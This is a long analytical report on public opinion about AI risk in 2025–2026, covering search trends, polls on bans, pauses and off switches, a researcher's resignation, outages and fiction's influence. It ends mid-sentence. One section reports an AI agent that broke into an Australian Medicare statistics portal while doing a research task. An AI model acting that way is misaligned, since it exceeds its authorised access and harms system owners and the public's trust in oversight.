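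The contrast between "AI extinction" and "AI suicide" is convincing, because searches for "AI suicide" rose after each of three separate reports. The evidence on "AI regulation" is weaker. Searches for it rose only once, in August 2025, although the first two deaths were also in the news, and the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply that same month. Searches for "AI extinction" rose that month too. CFG calls this incidental to the suicide story, but it could mean that people were searching more for everything about AI.

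Google Trends also shows relative search interest, not the number of searches. It sets the highest point on a chart to 100 and scales everything else to match, so a phrase can look close to zero because another phrase on the same chart had a much higher peak. And someone who searches for "AI regulation" may want rules, oppose them or be researching an essay.

### A breach of Australia's Medicare portal

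In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

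| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent hacks the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI finds the incident while reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs Medicare notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website was vulnerable |
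| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| Late September | The breach becomes public |
| 10 November | The government announces its plans for new rules |

Nobody in Australia knew about the breach for three months, so it had no effect on the public or on policy. Once it became public, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quickly told OpenAI's chief executive of his "extreme concern", and the government ordered a rapid review. In November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), AI companies will have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their systems, and a new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps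 to prevent their models from doing harm.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Albanese called the direct implications minor. But he added that "in other areas there might be more serious implications", as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports. Slovic and colleagues found the same reasoning in their studies of accidents as signals. If an agent breaks into a government website to finish a research task, that is evidence of how other agents might behave, even if the website holds only statistics.

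The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that before news of the breach broke, the Australian government was already preparing AI laws to start in 2027 and talking more forcefully about tighter regulation. It had also clashed with American technology companies over copyright and social media. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a legal duty to report breaches by their agents, which made that rule easier to adopt.

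The breach probably influenced the content of the plans more than the decision to have them. The company waited about a month to send an email, and a duty to report incidents quickly is an obvious response to that delay. The role of public opinion is less clear. Henry Fraser, a technology law researcher, thought the government had judged that local politics favoured action, but that judgement is not a measurement of what voters feel. Ministers may have acted mainly because the intruder had entered one of their own systems.

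### A researcher's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Like the warnings of 2014, this event consisted only of public statements.

Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings. This time, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, important staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

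The message lost detail as it spread. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quotes Coxon as writing that many of his colleagues privately fear that superhuman systems could "kill us all by the end of the decade". It also quotes Hubinger, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at above 10 percent but called the risk from present models low. Bloomberg's headline, *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), omits the colleagues, the date and the reference to future systems.

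Politicians then used the warnings for their own purposes. Senator Bernie Sanders cited them as evidence that the federal government must step in. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, repeated the phrase "gambling with our lives" in a video two days after the resignation. He called for a pause on AI models and on building data centres, which many voters opposed for other reasons, such as electricity costs.

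Coxon probably had little or no influence on the poll showing majority support for a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced the bill the week before he resigned. The poll came out the day after his resignation, so most or all respondents had probably answered before they could have heard of him. However, Common Dreams opens its article by mentioning the poll and warnings from AI whistleblowers together, so a reader could reasonably assume that the warnings had led to the result.

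### The November outages

In November 2026, a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the US National Security Agency. The FAA outage grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them, according to the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026).

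Mathis (2026) writes in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* that AI was nevertheless the "chief suspect", and also describes panic-buying and unproven theories about hackers. The suspicion had some basis, because AI tools had been finding security flaws in software faster than before and organisations were rushing to fix them. Hurried fixes can break things, and Mathis cites a newspaper report in which experts blamed most of the failures on such fixes. The administration's denial doesn't contradict this, since it concerned attackers and a link between the outages, not why companies were changing their software. "AI caused the outages" could therefore mean that an AI system had attacked the banks, which nobody had evidence for, or that engineers had made mistakes while repairing flaws that AI had found.

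Several unrelated failures in one week look like a pattern, but clusters also arise by chance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that major outages happen independently and average one a week. The chance of five or more in a given week is then

1 − e⁻¹ × (1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.4%

A week like this has about a 0.37 percent chance of occurring, but the chance of at least one in 52 weeks is 1 − 0.9963⁵², or about 17 percent. Mathis quotes a journalist who said the November cluster was probably a "lumpy coincidence".

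News reports can make a cluster of incidents look larger by what they group together. The Associated Press article of 19 November listed outages and technical errors. By 25 November, the version by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) also opened with a cyberattack on the CIA. It kept the official denial of a link but now listed a real attack alongside a faulty server upgrade.

Jake Smith, who makes videos about politics, told the Associated Press that people had handed their lives over to systems "we still, at this point, don't fully understand", and that the outages gave them "a sense of helplessness". Researchers would classify the first remark under unknown risk and the second under dread, so the outages may have affected how people see technology. President Trump's response was "It's life", and the outages didn't produce a political reaction like Australia's, perhaps partly because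 there was no single company to blame and no obvious rule that would have prevented all the failures.

### An 11-point rise in pessimism

Polls that repeat the same question are the best way to tell whether alarm is growing. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares a telephone survey of 1,397 American adults, conducted from 19 to 23 March 2026, with one from April 2025.

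| Answer | April 2025 | March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 44% | 55% | +11 |
| AI will do more good than harm in my daily life | 38% | 34% | −4 |
| No opinion on the above | 18% | 11% | −7 |
| AI will do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% | +10 |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% | +14 |
| I am concerned that AI may make my job obsolete (employed people) | 21% | 30% | +9 |
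| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% | 74% | +5 |

The 2026 survey had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the earlier survey was about as precise, the margin for a change between them is √(3.3² + 3.3²), or about 4.7 points. The 11-point rise is far too large to be chance, but the fall among optimists could be, so the rise may have come mostly from people who used to have no opinion. Quinnipiac interviewed different people each time, so nobody can trace who changed their mind.

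Demand for more regulation rose less than half as much as the expectation of harm. In experiments, warnings also affected beliefs about AI more than they affected support for rules. Most people in the experiments, too, already wanted more regulation at the start.

Americans also became more pessimistic about AI while using it more, so greater familiarity has evidently not made it seem safe. The share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent. In March 2026, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything.

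Earlier trends were less clear. CFG reports that about 60 percent of people in various polls between 2023 and 2025 were concerned about losing control of AI, with no strong evidence of growth. It also cites other surveys in which worry declined or optimism grew. In June 2025, after three years of prominent warnings, people surveyed by CFG's partner still ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

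### Why timing can't identify the cause

The three episodes of 2026 all came after March, so they cannot explain the 11-point rise that Quinnipiac found. A reader who sees that figure in an article on the Medicare breach could easily miss this.

The effects of events that did fall between the two surveys are also hard to judge. These events include the news of Adam Raine's death, reports of layoffs, disputes over data centres and the release of many new AI products. With only two surveys, it is impossible to tell whether any one of them accounts for all, part or none of the change. There may have been no decisive event, because a steady drift of one point a month over the 11 months between the surveys would produce the same result.

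More frequent surveys would make it easier to distinguish a sudden change in opinion from gradual drift. If pollsters had interviewed people in the week before an event and the week after, a drift of one point a month would account for only about a quarter of a point of any change. Reliably detecting a 5-point change would take about 1,600 people in each week. The comparison would also fail if another event happened in the same fortnight, as in September 2026, when the Medicare breach became public about two weeks after Coxon resigned.

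A comparison group deals with this problem better. Researchers could have asked the same questions in Australia and New Zealand before and after the breach became public. If worry rose by the same amount in both countries, the cause was probably international news about AI. If it rose by 6 points in Australia and 2 in New Zealand, the extra 4 points would be a reasonable estimate of the breach's effect, as long as opinion in the two countries had been moving in parallel and New Zealanders had paid little attention to the story. The estimate would cover only worry about AI, so researchers would have to ask separately whether Australians wanted the new regulator.

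### Does "amplification" mean exaggeration?

In everyday speech, amplifying a fear means making it bigger than it should be. Kasperson and colleagues encouraged this reading because in practice they judged public reactions against expert opinion, a baseline that isn't available for AI.

In 2014 and again in September 2026, some experts raised the alarm about AI and others rejected it. If Hubinger is right that AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade, the small number of searches for "AI extinction" shows that society has played down the risk. If Emily Bender is right that such warnings are unsubstantiated claims of power, headlines about the warnings exaggerate the danger. Search data and polls can't show which of them is right, because they measure only the size of the public reaction.

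Alarm about an incident isn't necessarily exaggerated just because the incident did little direct damage. The Medicare breach caused no known harm to patients, but it was evidence that an agent would break into a computer system without being told to. A government that waited for a serious injury before responding would be ignoring that evidence.

Researchers can check whether a message became less accurate as it spread without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A headline that turns a fear about future systems into an unqualified "AI could kill us all" omits information, whatever the true risk. The theory that hackers had caused the November outages went beyond the evidence, while the explanation about hurried repairs had some support. Studies of amplification could report separately how far a warning spread and how much of its original content remained.

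## Choosing between a ban, a pause and safety standards

In a September 2026 poll by the progressive firm Data for Progress, 68 percent of likely US voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. In June, only 21 percent of likely voters in an AI Policy Institute survey had preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to mandatory safety standards. Most of the gap probably comes from the alternatives offered, though opinion may also have shifted over the summer. People asked about a single bill tend to compare it with the present lack of rules, while people who can choose standards instead compare the ban with a milder measure that also promises safety.

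### The same ban against two alternatives

The AI Policy Institute, a non-profit organisation that conducts polls on advanced AI, questioned 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026. Unlike participants in the seven-country conjoint, they could choose a ban or no regulation at all as well as safety standards. Three of the questions were forced choices between two of these options:

| Choice | Stricter option | Looser option | Not sure |
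|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Temporary ban or standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

The share of people choosing a ban fell by 42 points when the alternative was safety standards instead of no regulation. It fell from 73 to 26 percent among Democrats and from 56 to 18 percent among Republicans.

In the full wording of the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), the ban would make it "illegal for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research had proved them safe. This amounts to a pause, so the survey compares support for a pause with support for safety standards and doesn't measure support for a permanent ban.

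Together, the three results give a rough idea of how voters rank the options. Suppose that people answer consistently and that nobody likes standards least. Then everyone who picks the ban over standards wants the ban most (21 percent), and everyone who picks no regulation over standards wants no regulation most (8 percent). Subtracting these people from the contest between the ban and no regulation leaves the preferences of everyone else:

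ban over no regulation: 63 − 21 = 42 percent

no regulation over ban: 17 − 8 = 9 percent

People whose first choice is neither a temporary ban nor unregulated AI prefer the ban of those two by more than four to one. The AI Policy Institute interprets support for the ban as more a rejection of unregulated AI than a call for prohibition. The figures fit that interpretation, but they also suggest that many voters who prefer standards would accept a ban if Congress failed to pass standards.

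### What the standards option promised

The wording helped the standards option, which said companies would have to build in guardrails that stop people from making bioweapons with AI and stop AI from "evading human control". Companies may not be able to guarantee this yet. The AI Policy Institute notes that supporters of regulation argue that keeping AI under human control is still an unsolved problem. Voters were in effect choosing between stopping until AI is safe and continuing with safety assumed, so a supporter of a pause could fairly object that the standards may not deliver that safety. More people might have chosen the ban if the standards option had said that companies must run tests, and that the tests could miss dangerous behaviour.

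The no-regulation option was unattractive because users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and its wording included no benefit of leaving companies alone, such as faster medical research. The institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached", but none of these three questions includes a downside of regulation.

Other questions in the survey included an objection or a moderate alternative. One began with a warning from officials that too much regulation could create red tape and slow American innovation, but 68 percent of respondents still chose a formal safety review, similar to the review of new drugs, over light-touch oversight, which 20 percent chose. Respondents also preferred required review to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent. Majorities evidently still want binding rules when they hear an objection or have a moderate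 alternative, though these margins are smaller than the 70-point margin over no regulation.

### Data centres with and without safeguards

The survey also asked about data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI. Two questions offered an identically worded ban on new data centres in the respondent's community, but with different alternatives. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific regulation, 57 percent chose the ban and 21 percent chose the data centres. When the alternative was data centres with safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38 percent, and 47 percent chose the data centres.

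The safeguards applied to the AI systems and included safety requirements, transparency rules, protections against extreme risks and help for workers who need retraining. They didn't address noise, water or electricity bills, which are common reasons to oppose a building next door. Some people may have chosen the ban in the first question because it was their only way to object to unregulated AI. Others may have changed their answer because of the help for workers. The option combined all these safeguards, so the results can't show which ones mattered.

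The AI Policy Institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached*, overstates the change. It describes "majority support" for the regulated data centre, but only 47 percent supported it. It also states that 72 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans would accept one, but those figures come from a third question that let people choose only between data centres with safeguards and data centres without them. When people could refuse a data centre, Democrats split 44 to 44 and Republicans favoured the regulated one by 54 to 29.

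Mentioning a cost can change opinion about as much as mentioning a safeguard. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 percent supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23 percent if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it would add $50.

Support for other goals also depends on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 71 percent gave priority to keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17 percent preferred to give developers freedom to innovate. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 23 percent put the country's lead in AI first and 73 percent chose safe and responsible development, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Quoting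 only one of these polls could make Americans look either eager to win an AI race or largely indifferent to it.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill would combine several measures, which Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* sets out:

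| Measure | How long it would last |
|---|---|
| Ban on developing or deploying superintelligent AI | Permanent |
| Pause on advanced AI development | Until a new federal agency has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models |
| Prison terms of up to 20 years, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies | As long as the pause and the ban |
| International agreements against superintelligence | No end date |

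The bill's definition of superintelligent AI covers systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or have dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". The announcement repeatedly mentions loss of control. Sanders and Casar call for bans on "systems that humanity cannot fully control" and systems "too powerful to control", respectively.

Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the pause and the ban as one proposal. Common Dreams reports that 25 percent opposed it and that support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and 63 percent among Republicans. The Common Dreams account doesn't mention the prison terms, which might have lowered support.

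A combined question can't show which part people liked. Some may have wanted only the pause, and others only the permanent ban. The pause would also end once a regulator had set rules, so a voter who prefers mandatory standards to a temporary ban could still support the bill as a way to get them. If opinion didn't change between June and September, at least 34 percent of voters (68 + 66 − 100) would hold both views.

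The 68 percent is also close to the 63 percent who chose a temporary ban over no regulation in June, as we would expect if people answer a question about a single bill by comparing it with the status quo. The same probably applies to the survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed, in which 63 to 70 percent of Americans supported bans. If the only bill before Congress is a strong one, support for that bill on its own is a reasonable guide to what voters would accept, but if someone proposes safety standards as a substitute, the 21 percent becomes more relevant.

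### "Never" and "not until it is safe"

A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults about "superhuman AI", which it defined in much the same way as superintelligence. The headline figure in the institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is the 64 percent who thought either that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. This figure combines two groups that want different laws. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, reports that 30 percent answered "never". The other 34 percent or so would allow superhuman AI once it is proven safe and controllable.

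When people could choose between a permanent ban and a conditional one, fewer than a third chose the permanent ban. The Sanders–Casar bill includes a permanent ban and had more than twice as much support, although the wording, sample and year were all different.

In another part of the survey, people rated several approaches to AI development one at a time. An "immediate pause" until AI is proven safe had 64 percent support, and slow, heavily regulated development had 73 percent. At least 37 percent must have supported both, although developers can't do both at the same time. Some may have wanted a pause first and regulated development afterwards. Others may have approved of anything that sounded cautious. Neither explanation accounts for the people who work in AI, some of whom must have supported both unrestricted and heavily regulated development. Among them, 52 percent supported unrestricted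 development, and even more supported heavily regulated development.

Respondents had also read a description of superhuman AI, which said that critics warn of "extreme risks" and that such systems could outmanoeuvre human organisations. They rated possible reasons against developing it, including human extinction. The description also mentioned enormous benefits, which respondents rated too, so it is hard to say which way the material swayed them. It made them better informed, or at least more recently reminded of the arguments, than voters who hear about a bill on the news.

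Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. Those who opposed building it did not necessarily want to make doing so a crime.

### Why almost everyone wants an off switch

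The most popular measure in the AI Policy Institute survey was an off switch. People read the statement "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", and 86 percent agreed. The institute used the same format for two other statements about control. For eight other measures, four of which are in the table, it gave supporters' and critics' arguments before asking whether people supported the measure.

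| Measure | Format | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch | Statement only | 86% | 6% |
| Congress should address loss of control | Statement only | 84% | 7% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | Statement only | 82% | 8% |
| Safety tests by companies before release | Both sides' arguments | 71% | 13% |
| Formal safety review before release | Both sides' arguments | 65% | 19% |
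| National-security testing by government experts | Both sides' arguments | 59% | 23% |
| Shared international safety standards | Both sides' arguments | 55% | 26% |

All three statements presented without arguments got more support than any of the eight measures presented with arguments, which got 55 to 71 percent. This could be because the three statements are about control or because respondents saw no arguments against them. The institute never asked about an off switch with a critic's objection attached, or about international standards without one, so the survey can't separate the two explanations.

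Agree-or-disagree questions raise support partly through the habit of agreeing with everything, which may also have affected the survey that Bullock and colleagues analysed. If a share a of people have this habit and a share p of everyone else truly supports the measure, the measured support is

a + (1 − a) × p

The eight measures with arguments averaged about 65 percent support. If 10 percent of people agreed with everything, the same measures presented as bare statements would average 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.65, or about 68 percent. More than half of all voters would have to agree with whatever they read for the measures to reach 84 percent, the average of the three control statements. That is implausible, so automatic agreement probably explains only a small part of the gap between the two averages.

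A bare statement can also include an argument for agreeing with it. The one about Congress combines the claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control of these systems" with a call for Congress to address it. Few people would say that a serious risk should go unaddressed, and someone who doubts the risk but thinks Congress should look into it has no accurate answer to give.

Support may also be higher when a question mentions no objection to the policy, but the evidence is mixed. The advocacy group Demand Progress reports in *Instead of Listening to Americans* that 79 percent of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, while 57 percent wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress". The mention of slower progress may account for some of that difference, but so may distrust of government. In the survey Bullock and colleagues used, rewriting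 a question about a six-month pause from the critics' point of view lowered support by only about three points. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland found in 2025 that Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, yet majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI.

A policy's content affects support even when the question format is the same. Safety testing by companies had 12 points more support than testing by government experts, although both questions included objections about slowing American AI. Critics of the government tests also warned that officials would have too much influence over private companies, and some voters may not want officials involved in testing.

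### Dread of losing control, or no visible cost?

Uncontrollability is part of the definition of dread risk, so a policy meant to keep AI under control addresses the fear directly. If people dread AI mainly because it might escape human control, they would probably prefer an off switch to a new testing office.

The simpler explanation is that an off switch sounds free and is easy to picture, since people already have them on their kettles and cars. The statement didn't say how the switch would work, who would control it or what it would cost. The AI Policy Institute lists several things an off switch could mean, including licensing the specialised chips that run AI, revoking access to a model and cutting the power to a data centre. Licensing would require tracking who buys chips, and shutting down a widely used model could disrupt hospitals and banks. Support might be quite different if people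 considered these consequences.

Measures with no special connection to control have been just as popular. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89 percent of adults supported making companies disclose safety test results, and the same share supported independent review of the most powerful systems. Fewer, 80 percent, supported letting the federal government block a risky system, which would give it much more control. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 76 percent thought employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, a rule people can support without fearing a catastrophe. Fewer than 6 percent disagreed, about as few as rejected the off switch.

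Mentioning loss of control didn't guarantee high support either. In the question on international standards, supporters argued that cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control "don't stop at national borders", but the standards had the lowest support of the eight measures presented with arguments. Opponents replied that China would continue without restrictions, which may have frightened people out of supporting the standards.

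Some evidence does favour control. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People rated all these goals in the same way, with no trade-offs stated, so the question format can't explain why control rated so far above innovation. But protecting workers rated about as highly as control, and the fear of losing a job is different from the fear of losing control of a machine.

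These polls can't show which explanation is right, because none measured how much people dreaded AI or tried to change that dread. Pollsters could start by asking randomly assigned groups about an off switch and about disclosure of test results, mentioning a realistic drawback of each policy to some groups but not others. If the off switch lost its lead when its drawback was mentioned, it would more likely be popular because it seemed to have few drawbacks. Pollsters would also need each person's dread ratings to see whether the people who dread AI most are the ones willing to accept the drawbacks.

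### Sponsors and independent polls

Several of these polls come from organisations with a stake in the answer. The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 pause letter. Data for Progress shares the progressive politics of the bill's two sponsors. The AI Policy Institute describes its work as independent, but in its *New Polling* an official of the AI Policy Network, a group that campaigns for AI legislation, cites "our polling" as evidence that voters want lawmakers to act. A survey in which mandatory standards beat both a ban and no regulation suits such a campaign. The answers may still be accurate, but the organisations that commission polls choose which options to offer and how to describe them, and those choices can move support by 40 points.

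Independent polls show that most Americans put caution ahead of speed. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully to manage risks and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 80 percent wanted regulation to put the public interest first and 19 percent wanted it to put innovation first, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026). In the August 2026 Rutgers survey, a smaller majority of 59 percent favored strict regulation, while 25 percent favored minimal regulation.

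Almost nobody opposes careful development, which could mean a ban, a pause, safety standards or just a slower release schedule. None of these questions offered a choice between a ban and safety standards, so they don't confirm the AI Policy Institute's central result. The closest independent finding is the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

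Many people are undecided even about slowing AI development, but a forced choice can make opinion look more settled than it is. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said slowing development would be good and 13 percent said it would be bad, so about a third gave neither answer. When the same poll made people choose between safety and the country's lead, only about 4 percent gave neither answer.

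Voters also agree less about who should oversee AI. In the December Fox News poll, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. In May, voters split 51 to 49 on whether the United States should coordinate regulation with other countries or act alone, and in June a modest 55 percent supported shared international standards. Any law has to name a regulator, and the Sanders–Casar bill would create a new federal agency and seek agreements abroad, the subjects on which voters agree least.

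## Whether fictional images of AI steer support to the wrong measures

There is hardly any evidence that fictional images of AI change which safety measures people support. Whether people prefer a ban or safety standards may depend on what they imagine going wrong, and some critics worry that films distort this choice. They argue that stories tend to feature humanlike, hostile machines and that people borrow their picture of the danger from those stories. On this view, people then back measures that would stop a hostile machine and neglect less dramatic ones such as testing, incident reporting and security. Interviews suggest that people do borrow images from films, though they seldom treat them as forecasts.

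### A legal case against pauses and licences

A law journal article applies the argument to three proposals for advanced AI: an industry pause, a moratorium imposed by law, and a new federal licensing agency. It points out that films and television series have for decades shown computers, robots and androids that rebel, malfunction or try to exterminate humanity. It argues, drawing on social science research, that such stories encourage audiences to see AI negatively.

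According to the article, a pause or moratorium could be hard to lift because of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer existing arrangements, and licensing could stifle innovation and reduce competitiveness. The article concludes that policymakers should account for science fiction's distorting influence before they decide.

These drawbacks are worth weighing, but they have nothing to do with films. If a licensing agency would stifle innovation, it would do so whether its supporters had watched *The Terminator* or read technical papers. Status quo bias makes existing rules hard to remove, but it also makes a country without AI rules slow to adopt any. Surveys of science fiction viewers have had conflicting results, so it is far from certain that the genre turns people against AI.

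Licensing is also an odd example of a policy that people might pick up from films, since in those a hero usually destroys the machine and inspectors play no part.

AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* argues that AI executives rely on *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* to shift attention from current harms to potential ones. The campaign group expects these films to protect companies from regulation, while the other critics expect them to produce too much of it, and they can't both be right about the overall effect.

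### Do stories favour hostile machines?

Critics often rely on experts' impressions for evidence about the stories themselves. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 academics in summer 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, asking which stories about AI were common and which were missing. The academics mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other science fiction example, followed by HAL, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

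The experts complained that such stories put AI in a humanlike body and leave out the people who design and operate it. One suggested replacing "AI" with "software" and checking whether the story still makes sense. Another expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator". The experts wanted stories about ordinary uses in factories, farms and postal sorting, where the benefits are real but too small to attract attention.

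Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what experts believe about AI stories, not the stories themselves. They also assumed in their questions that some stories dominate. Whether a story is misleading depends on what AI turns out to do. In the interviews, which took place more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, one expert dismissed human-level AI as a question for science fiction, a dismissal that is harder to justify now.

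### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

Some people who fear AI also object to reasoning about it from fiction. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, complained in a 2007 essay that when he brought up advanced AI, the first reply mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. A summary of the essay reposted by MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence* describes the mistake as drawing conclusions from statements "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction".

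Yudkowsky's main point is that a forecaster can spread probability over many outcomes, while a novelist has to pick one and fill in the details. Each detail makes the whole story less likely. If a plot depends on ten independent details and each has an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

Storytellers also choose plots that are fun to watch. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without another civilisation to replace it. Such an ending may be more probable than humans defeating robot warriors, but it would be less fun to watch.

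Yudkowsky worries that viewers treat a film as something that once happened elsewhere, even though few believe they have seen the future. They object, for example, that building a smart AI led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. The comparison also affects which questions people consider. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* asks who would win a war between humans and machines, and may never ask how an AI's design affects what it does.

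The essay is persuasive about how people should reason. As evidence of how they do reason, it offers mostly Yudkowsky's own conversations.

### What sixty students could imagine

Vicsek and Pinter (2026) provide better evidence in *Envisioning AI futures*. They interviewed 60 non-STEM students in Budapest, half before the release of ChatGPT and half after. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and, separately, to say what they expected to happen.

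Fifty of the 60 brought up science fiction unprompted. About a third used a film as shorthand, like the student who described a bad future as "Like the Matrix!" Only eight thought the genre hadn't influenced them, and seven of them mentioned it anyway. One student felt influenced by *The Terminator* without having seen it.

Good futures were harder to describe. Students mentioned better health care, smart homes and robots that cook and clean, but usually without much detail. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap".

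The students borrowed images from films, but most thought the films exaggerated some truth, and only two considered them highly realistic. The students typically put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied more on their own experience with AI and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions.

The Budapest study's questions probably encouraged people to mention films, since many films are about "a very negative future" with robots. When Brewer and colleagues asked Americans for the first thing that came to mind about AI, only about 11 percent mentioned science fiction. Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that the Budapest sample was also small and unrepresentative.

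They argue that the imagination gap could limit democratic debate, because people need an attractive future to work towards. One remedy they suggest is backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to find the steps that would lead there.

The gap might also lead people to favour bans over standards, though the interviews didn't cover policy. Picturing a disaster is enough to make someone want to ban its cause, but to support standards, they have to imagine AI that people have made safe. Any such effect can't be very strong, because three times as many voters in the AI Policy Institute's June survey chose safety standards as chose a temporary ban.

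### An experiment on humanlike language

Ordinary words such as "thinks" and "decides" can also make software sound like a person. Freire and colleagues warn that this language may shift blame from a company to its AI, because people who talk about the AI's "bad decision" may forget who built and sold it. This concern has some older support. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) cites an experiment by Epstein and co-authors in which people gave an AI more responsibility for a painting after reading a description of the AI as a humanlike agent instead of a tool.

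Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, ran a broader test. They recruited Americans online between January and May 2026 and analysed the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Most participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. Half of these readers got a version in humanlike language, and the others got a plain version with the same facts. For example, nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" in the humanlike version, or "the mechanisms behind them" in the plain one.

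Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the company and the AI by their responsibility for various mishaps. They also said whether humans might lose control of AI and how far testing can prevent harm. The effect of the language is

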